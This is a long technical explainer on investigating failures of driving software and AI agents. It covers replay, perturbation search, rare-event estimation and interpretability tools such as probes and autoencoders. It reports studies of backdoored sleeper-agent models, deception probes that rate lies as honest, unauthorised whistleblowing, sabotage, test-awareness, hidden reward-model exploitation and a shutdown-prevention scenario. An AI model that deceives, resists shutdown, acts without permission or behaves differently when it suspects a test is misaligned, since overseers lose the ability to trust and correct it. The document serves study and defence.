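In a log replay, engineers feed the recorded camera, radar and laser data into the driving software and examine its output, which has no effect on the recorded scene. This works well for questions about perception, such as whether and how early the software detects the pedestrian, but badly for questions about driving. If the software now brakes at 6 metres per second squared, one second earlier than it did in the incident, the car is 3 metres behind its recorded position by the end of that second. The recorded images no longer match what the cameras would see, the recorded cyclist still swerves to avoid the car's original position, and a recorded van following behind may drive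 through the simulated car.

An interactive simulation replaces the recorded road users with models that react. The van brakes and the cyclist may not swerve, but the result depends on how well those models imitate people. A collision that disappears when every simulated driver is attentive may return when one reacts half a second later. The investigator should repeat the simulation with several plausible behaviours and report how many of them end in a collision. Running the unchanged software first is also useful, since a simulator that can't reproduce the original crash offers little evidence about how to avoid it.

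Tool calls also make an agent's incident hard to replay. Recorded tool responses work only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it searches for a different order number, the recording contains no response, and someone has to supply one from a simulated tool or a restored copy of the database. Real tools are often too dangerous to use because, for example, replaying a refund would move real money. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools. But a simulated tool that never times out or returns stale data may remove the condition that caused the failure.

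Even a carefully isolated copy of the environment may not reproduce the original run. Shen and colleagues re-executed the recorded commands of 94 coding runs in fresh copies of the original environment and checked each response against the log. Only 70 runs matched throughout, and the researchers dropped the others, whose commands printed values that change from run to run. An investigator with a single incident can't replace it with an easier one, and may have to settle for resampling from an approximate state.

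### Asking a model to find the mistake

Replays are slow and expensive, so developers often give the log to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task was to name the agent and the step responsible for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

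The definition is counterfactual, but the experts labeled the failures by reading the logs, and nobody reran the systems to check. Later work suggests that this makes the labels unreliable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always choosing the last step, without reading the log, scores 67% to 96% on the benchmark data they examined. They also replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task could still be completed.

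Another approach is to insert an error into a successful run, so that the error's location is known. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, contains 12,326 failures made this way. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors in *Who&When Pro* can leave clues to their location. In one set of runs, picking the last step that contained any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

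Newer models are still poor at finding the step where a run went wrong when their answers are checked against replay. Shen and colleagues gave their 47 failed runs to four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. Of the 188 answers, 7 named the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance of success did not fall at all at about two-thirds of the steps the models picked. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

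Models are better at proposing a repair than at identifying what went wrong, since several different changes can fix the same run. In the back-office test, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points over the control, although its lead over the other models could be due to chance. A model's account of what went wrong is therefore best used as a list of factors to try in counterfactual replays.

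### Starting again from the beginning

A complete rerun is the simplest procedure, assumes the least about where the failure began, and often gives a clear answer. Before examining individual failures, Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 and failed every time on 28, so the outcome was the same in all eight runs for 70% of the tasks. However, eight successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

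Canale and Soulis used reruns to select the failures for their benchmark. They repeated 124 failed tasks twice each and called a failure systematic if at least two of the three attempts failed, which left 78. This test is lenient, because if an agent fails a task 30% of the time, a single failure has a 51% chance of being called systematic. Canale and Soulis then replayed each run from its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept only those that succeeded at most once in five tries, which removed 16 of the 78.

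They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which passed 92% of one group of tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, only three failures met the two-out-of-three test, and replays of those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. As agents improve, more of the remaining failures may be intermittent like these, and an investigator will learn very little about them from two or three reruns.

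### What the result allows an investigator to conclude

If resampling from a faithful replay produces the same class of failure again, the investigator can reject the idea that the original was a freak draw and can estimate how often the system fails from the restored point. These findings apply only to the restored conditions, which may be rare, like the refund agent's order paid with a discontinued gift card. If the failure disappears when one factor changes but keeps occurring in the control, the investigator can also identify something the failure depends on, though that factor may not be the only cause or the best thing to fix.

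If the failure does not recur, the investigator should first check whether the replay restored the right conditions. A missing random-number position, a healthy server or an overly cooperative simulated driver can each hide a defect. If the conditions were restored correctly, twenty clean replays favour a one-off by about 1,250 to 1 over a defect that causes failure 30% of the time in those conditions, but by less than 2 to 1 over one that causes it 3% of the time. The investigator can then report an upper limit on the failure rate from the restored point, such as 14%, but cannot yet call the failure a one-off.

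## Searching for other failures near the incident

A car that fails to detect pedestrians at one crossing in a particular evening light is much less dangerous than one that fails to detect them at every unlit crossing, but both could fail a replay of the same incident. Investigators can distinguish the two by perturbation search, which means running the system on many variations of the incident and recording where it fails.

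### What counts as near

A useful variation could really occur, and the investigator knows what the system ought to do in it. The table gives some examples.

| System | Nearby variation | Too far |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scene | the pedestrian starts half a second earlier or walks 10% faster | the pedestrian appears from nowhere, one metre ahead |
| Medical image | a slightly different exposure or patient position | blurring that hides the tumour |
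| Patient record | an age of 71 instead of 68, or one missing blood test | a test result that changes the diagnosis |
| Agent | a reworded request, a similar task, or a tool that responds slowly | a request that makes the harmful action correct |

In a driving scene, nearness to the incident is mostly physical, because a simulator can set speeds, positions, light and sensor noise directly. In medicine, nearness has to be judged clinically. Erasing a five-millimetre shadow from an X-ray changes very few pixels but may make a cancer patient look healthy, whereas brightening the whole image changes every pixel without affecting the diagnosis.

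An investigator can vary the wording, task and environment of an agent's incident. For the false murder tip, they could reword the test instructions, replace the tip form with a job application, or put a real description of a suspect on the page. If the model also invents facts for the job application, the defect extends well beyond police tips.

### One factor at a time, or all at once

The simplest search changes one factor and repeats each version enough times to estimate a failure rate. Anthropic did this in 2025 to study why models sometimes report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instructions that let the model act on its own lowered GPT-5's average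 score for unauthorised reporting from about 0.25 to below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the company leaders' involvement usually had a smaller effect.

Changing one factor at a time misses failures that need a combination of changes. A car may handle dusk alone and rain alone but fail in rain at dusk. Ten factors with two settings each give ten single changes but 1,024 combinations.

Random sampling varies all the factors at once, drawing each from its usual range. It can find combinations of factors that cause failures, and it estimates the failure rate for the whole region around the incident. But if only 1 variation in 10,000 fails, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no failures.

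### Steering a simulator towards a crash

Adaptive stress testing makes the search concentrate on failures. In this method, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, a program controls the surroundings of the system under test. For a car, the procedure is roughly this:

1. At each moment, the program chooses a disturbance, such as the pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading.
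2. It gains points for causing a collision and loses points for using improbable disturbances.
3. Over many simulated runs, it learns which choices score best, and so finds a likely route to a collision.

Early versions of adaptive stress testing needed a separate search for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed this limit in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* and demonstrated the result on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. This helps an investigator, who wants to know about the range of starting positions around the one in the incident.

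A collision found this way may not be the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type of crash repeatedly. They built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures. Without such a change, a hundred simulated crashes might all involve a pedestrian stepping out too late for the car to stop.

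### Checking answers without an answer key

A search that produces thousands of variations also needs a way to judge the outputs. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, does this by comparing outputs with one another. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 7.3 still knows that a squaring program should give the same result for 7.3 and −7.3. Likewise, rewording a question shouldn't change a model's answer.

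Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules and ran 36 of them on GPT-4 and two other models, in about 561,000 tests. The models broke the rule in 18% of tests. When the researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a variation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, the software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", so the question no longer made sense. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies whether automatic checks of meaning make such tests more valid.

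The method can miss a defect that produces the same wrong answer every time, because it tests for consistency. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the rule still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the variation. But an investigator usually knows what the right answer was in the incident, and can compare the model's answer to every variation with that.

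Running each variation once is also not enough. Cho and colleagues repeated the 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed all ten times, although 62% failed at least six times.

### Automated auditors

Writing variations of an agent's incident by hand is laborious, because each needs a user, tools and files that respond sensibly over many steps. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to do most of this work. The researcher writes a short description of the situation to test, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the tools and talks to the target model. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts so that people can read the worst ones first. The first release included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions.

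An investigator could describe the incident in the seed and ask for variations of it. But the auditor normally invents the setting as it goes, so ten runs from one seed may involve ten different companies with different files. This variety is useful for exploring, but it makes the runs hard to compare. To test a single factor, the investigator should fix the files, tools and instructions in advance. Someone should also read the transcripts to check whether the auditor pushed the target into the failure.

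Petri, whose development Anthropic has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, tests many behaviours in little depth. Its third version connects to Bloom, a companion tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth. Bloom is probably the better fit once an incident has shown which behaviour to look for.

### Neighbours in real data

Investigators can also look for real cases that resemble the incident. One method, slice discovery, groups a model's errors on cases with known correct answers to find types of case (slices) on which the model does badly. It suits medical imaging, where models can fail on particular subgroups of patients.

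*Domino* (2022), a well-known method for images, uses a model trained on pictures and text together to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It then groups the images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the predictions of the model under test. Finally, it looks for a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's, to describe in readable terms what the errors have in common. *LADDER* (2024) also relies on language, and its test data include mammograms. Patient records are easier to search if one recorded feature causes the errors, because one can go through the categories of each feature, as *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) notes.

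Searching many slices will turn up some bad ones by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of images of every kind. If someone sorts 10,000 images into 200 slices of 50, about eight slices will have an error rate of 12% or more by chance. Domino's grouping uses the model's predictions, which makes this problem worse. So before treating the incident's slice as a defect, the investigator should measure the error rate again on new cases that fit the same description.

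### From failures found to a failure rate

A search can find many failures without showing how often any of them will happen in ordinary use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* about automated red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but it tries bad inputs far more often than users would.

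To get a rate, the investigator has to multiply two numbers. Suppose the system fails in 30% of cases of a certain type, and this type makes up 1 in 10,000 uses:

0.30 × 1/10,000 = 3 failures per 100,000 uses

A service with a million uses a day would fail this way about 30 times a day.

Random sampling near the incident can give the 30% failure rate, but only if the sample resembles the mix of cases that occurs in use. The frequency of such cases, 1 in 10,000, has to come from logs or other records of use and is often less certain. If 60 of 200 sampled variations fail, the 95% limits on the failure rate are 24% and 37%. If the logs contain 10 such cases in 100,000 uses, the 95% limits on their frequency are about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 5,400. Most of the uncertainty is then in the frequency, so running another thousand variations would hardly improve the final estimate.

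### Importance sampling

When failures are too rare for ordinary sampling, importance sampling can estimate their frequency by producing them too often on purpose and then correcting for it. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in normal use, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*) over the failures among *k* test runs

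For example, suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at dusk, and 1 in every 1,000 crossings is like this. A tester simulates 1,000 crossings, half of them like this, and the car fails in 200. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.002/1,000, or 4 in 10,000 crossings. An ordinary sample of 1,000 crossings would most likely have had no failures.

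In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did the same for a language model's replies to a fixed question. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more readily, then reweighted the results to match the original. Their estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside investigators rarely have.

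They also had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. For one question, the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An investigator who replays only the exact words of an incident could therefore misjudge by several orders of magnitude how often the model replies harmfully when other users make the same request.

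If the test distribution almost never includes some type of failure, importance sampling will usually leave that type out of its estimate without any warning. The method also produces many failures by design, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

Newer methods relax some of the requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of their sampling to partly written replies that seem to be heading for a failure. Eshra and colleagues need only the model's replies, and can estimate a rare behaviour's probability from as few as 200. But these probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

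### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on extrapolation from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when every reply in the test was harmless.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Using ten times as many queries shrank the exponent by a third. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The actual method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which turns this pattern into a straight line, and fits the line to the ten highest scores.

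The researchers tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid shutdown. In the misuse tests, their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. To save time, most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed replies that gave the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful reply, and found that results from 30% of their reworded questions predicted the worst risks in the other 70% well.

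The forecast assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real user messages marked as toxic, measuring how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the worst messages were riskier than forecast. They show that this happens whenever real use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks, because the forecast is then based only on ordinary inputs. An incident may be the first sign of such an input. The investigator should check whether the original test set contained anything like it and, if not, disregard any reassuring forecast based on that set.

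### Would the same search find failures anywhere?

A strong search will find failures in almost any model. Eshra and colleagues looked for replies that run on far too long and found them in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the same question is often enough to find a failure. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single try and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues add that searches which optimise for a behaviour can find examples too rare to come up in practice. So three hundred failures found near an incident may be due more to the strength of the search than to whatever caused the incident.

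A matched control can show whether failures are concentrated near the incident. The investigator runs the same search around ordinary cases, with the same kinds of variation, the same number of attempts and the same rules for judging a failure. Suppose the investigator finds 300 failures per 1,000 attempts near the incident and 280 elsewhere. Failures are then about as common around ordinary cases, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three if the true rates were equal. If the count elsewhere is only 5, the defect is local, and the investigator can start testing how far it extends.

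A result of 300 against 280 could still mean the system has a systematic defect. If the search sampled variations as they occur in use, the system fails more than a quarter of the time almost everywhere, and the incident was one example of a general weakness. If the search looked for the worst variations, both numbers mostly reflect how much effort went into finding them.

For the comparison, it is better to use, say, 20 ordinary cases with 50 variations each than a thousand variations of one easy case. The cases should match the incident in whatever affects difficulty, such as time of day for a car or length of task for an agent, because hard cases have more failures around them than easy ones, even in a system with no particular defect. The investigator should choose them without looking at whether the system succeeded. If the incident's neighbourhood has a higher failure rate than all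 20 of the others, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21.

Another system can also serve as the control. Lee describes a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. An investigator could use it to compare the software in the incident with the previous release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested their auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models, which is much better evidence for the method than three detections alone. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

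Controls can correct the explanation for a failure as well as the count of failures. In the whistleblowing study, Anthropic included "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, and models sometimes tried to report that too. Without this control, the researchers might have concluded that the models were reacting only to harm.

### Unrealistic variations

Some variations are impossible, such as a pedestrian who changes direction faster than a person can. Failures on these should not count towards a failure rate, though they may hint at the mechanism. To keep the comparison fair, someone who does not know the results should remove the impossible cases from both the control search and the search near the incident.

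Language models may also notice that a scenario is artificial and behave better than they would in real use. This affects attempts to recreate the 2026 Claude incidents in simulation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities for misbehaviour harder to spot, and some models missed them, so a lower failure count after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

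Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested realism by showing a judge model one audit and one real session and asking which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit half the time. It picked the audit 4.6% of the time when the auditor used Petri's usual invented material, and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code. The target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks at about the same rate in both cases, but the researchers caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

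Real materials helped much less when the task itself looked like a test. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, audits with real materials almost never fooled the judge. Rewriting the scenario as well raised the success rate to only 19.3%.

An investigator can start from a real event, using the original instructions, tools and files if somebody saved them. Dish, an add-on to Petri, makes this easier for coding agents because, according to Meridian Labs, it tests the model inside the same software it normally runs in. The investigator can then change one detail of the real situation, which leaves Petri's auditor much less to invent.

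## Looking inside the model

A perturbation search might show that the model behind the false murder tip also invents facts in job applications and insurance claims. The search would not show whether one flaw causes all three, because different flaws can produce similar text. An investigator who can read the model's activations may be able to determine this, and to check whether the same mechanism is active on inputs that have not yet led to errors.

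Investigators can examine a model's activations from a failed run without reproducing the failure. A language model computes its activations from the preceding text, so anyone with the saved transcript and the same model can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. This helps with rare failures, such as one that appears in only 3 runs out of 100.

What activations can show depends on where in the transcript the investigator looks. Once the model has written a false claim, the claim becomes part of its input, so later activations will reflect it whatever caused it. A failed run and a successful one have identical activations up to the point where their transcripts first differ. Those shared activations can show what made the model liable to fail, but not why this run failed when 97 others didn't, because the difference came from random sampling.

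### From a hypothesis to a mechanism

For the false tip, an internal investigation could go like this:

1. Form a hypothesis. Perhaps the model treated the police page as an exercise, in which any plausible content would do.
2. Find a representation, meaning a pattern of activations, that is present when the model fails this way.
3. Compare it with matched controls, such as police pages on which the model left the form blank. A pattern that appears on both may represent nothing more than "police".
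4. Alter the pattern during a run and see whether the rate of invented tips changes.
5. Look for the pattern on other inputs, and test whether it predicts failures there.

The last step addresses most directly whether the failure will recur. Suppose the investigator picks 50 webpages where the pattern is strong and 50 where it is weak, without knowing what the model does on any of them, and runs the model once on each. If the model invents facts on 15 of the first group and 1 of the second, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The pattern would then identify a class of inputs on which the model tends to fail, even if nobody can yet describe that class.

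### Linear probes

At each token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training sets the weights so that the score is high on examples with some property and low on examples without it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents". These are models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and used the average difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's weights. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Even so, the probe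 detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

An investigator with one incident has almost no failures to train a probe on, so a probe that needs no examples of failure is attractive. But the trigger changed the activations of these purpose-built models so much that many different probes would have detected it. A defect that arose by accident may be much harder to detect.

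### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label.

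| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good except in the third column. The neural network probe could memorise almost anything, so its high accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo.

A control has to rule out the shortcuts a probe could use in the case at hand. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a problem. Copies from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position.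 The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

Even a probe that passes such controls shows only that the information is present in the model. The model may compute something early on and never use it again. A medical image model, for instance, may encode both a tumour and the make of the scanner, and base its diagnosis on the scanner. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which an investigator then has to test by intervening on the model.

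### Probes for deception

Good results from deception probes can carry over poorly to other settings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same factual statements under instructions to be honest or to be deceptive, and trained a probe to detect which instruction the model had received. On tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

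Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same method to the model Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The AUROC was 0.984 on a set in which the model was explicitly told to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on a set in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. Across 2,000 variants of the probe, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained under 3%.

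A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because it means the probe usually rated lies as more honest than honest answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also cites a score of 0.261 for a model that had learned to deceive because training rewarded it. The paper suggests that such a probe may have learned to detect the answer the task calls for instead of the true answer, since the two are always the same in its training examples. A probe that had learned this would rate a lie as honest whenever the task called for one.

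*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, all the lies followed a similar template, and the probe may have detected the template.

The information was usually present in the model. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So an investigator should not expect an off-the-shelf deception probe to show whether a model is at fault. It is better to use resampling and perturbation search to collect failures like the one in the incident, then train a probe on those.

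### Changing the activations

Interventions can show whether the model uses a representation. One option is to remove it. If *w* is the list of weights from a linear probe, then

*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

is the same activation with everything that the probe responds to taken out. If the failure becomes rarer and the model otherwise works as before, the representation probably contributes to the failure. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information in a second place, so this result does not clear the representation.

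Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. An investigator could take the suspect pattern from the police page, insert it while the model reads a harmless newsletter form, and see whether the model then invents facts. If it does, the pattern is enough to produce the failure in that setting.

To steer a model, the investigator adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the model's activations *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, and watches how behaviour changes as *α* grows. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on requests it accepted from its average activations on requests it refused. Strengthening or weakening that direction strongly changed how often the model refused.

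Interventions need controls too, because almost any large enough change to the activations will disturb behaviour. Steering with a random direction of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone, and testing the model on a few unrelated tasks shows whether it has become worse at everything. Even with these controls, steering may affect several representations at once or work through a process the model doesn't normally use. Steering is still much better evidence than a correlation that the representation influences the failure, but it doesn't explain the whole mechanism.

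### Sparse features and the toxic persona

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into a very large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Few features are active at once, and the investigator can see which ones were active during the incident.

With only one incident, too many features will have been active in the failed run but not in the control runs by coincidence. If an autoencoder has 2.1 million features, each active by coincidence in 1% of runs, about 19,000 of them would be active in the failed run and in none of ten control runs. With three failures on unrelated inputs, only about two features would by coincidence be active in all three and in none of the controls. This is another reason to search for nearby failures before looking inside the model.

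In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder of that size. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. When they then asked the model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Someone who saw only that reply might well have called it a fluke. Earlier researchers had named this spread of bad behavior from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

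The researchers compared activations before and after the training and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers without making the model incoherent. The strongest of the ten was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the retrained models. The increase in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

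The feature increased even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. The internal measurement therefore revealed a change that the behavioural test missed until a larger share of the data was bad.

Wang and colleagues also say their case was easy because they already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it without much sampling, and had copies of the model from before and after a short, narrow course of training. An investigator with one rare failure may have none of these advantages.

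### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders turn activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models at Anthropic. Each uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accuracy, which the researchers measure as

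fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the originals)

Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, a fault that could easily have passed for a glitch. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user's message reached the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. In five conversations, in which the model switched to a different language each time, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

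The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, and they found such data when they looked. The data is stronger evidence than the descriptions because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder being right. The researchers had also identified a cause that someone could remove.

The team tested another description by intervening on Opus 4.6 as it finished a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The team changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Patching in the edited activation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed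 the rhyme in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention may therefore only mean that the investigator chose the wrong layer.

The descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one released autoencoder using its second half as the judge. The judge preferred the correct description to one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the two descriptions differed in a single claim, the judge was right only 60.2% of the time across 35 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing.

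A more basic objection is that these tools may only be reconstructing the text the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this on earlier tools by recovering the input text from an activation and giving it to an ordinary language model. The ordinary model did as well as one of the tools on half of that tool's tasks. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence against the objection. It used three copies of a model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word. The same text produced a different reading in each copy, which the text alone can't explain.

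Relying on one description is also risky because it comes with no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied related tools that answer questions about activations. For free-text answers, the best guide to reliability was the agreement among twenty sampled answers.

Investigators can also use the descriptions to check whether a model thinks a recreated incident is a test. The same question arises for the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. On 10 of 16 standard evaluations, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. These percentages are useful for comparing two versions of a scenario, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes that it is being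 tested.

### What the tools add to ordinary testing

Researchers have tested tools for looking inside a model by planting a defect and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model on invented documents about a fictional research paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It would add chocolate to a recipe, for example, or avoid recommending a doctor. These behaviors look trivial and unrelated, but they share one cause, which three of four teams of human investigators found.

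In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI agent. Earlier successes had depended on access to the model's training data. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the shared cause without that data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the activations, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The natural language autoencoder did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual oddities. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

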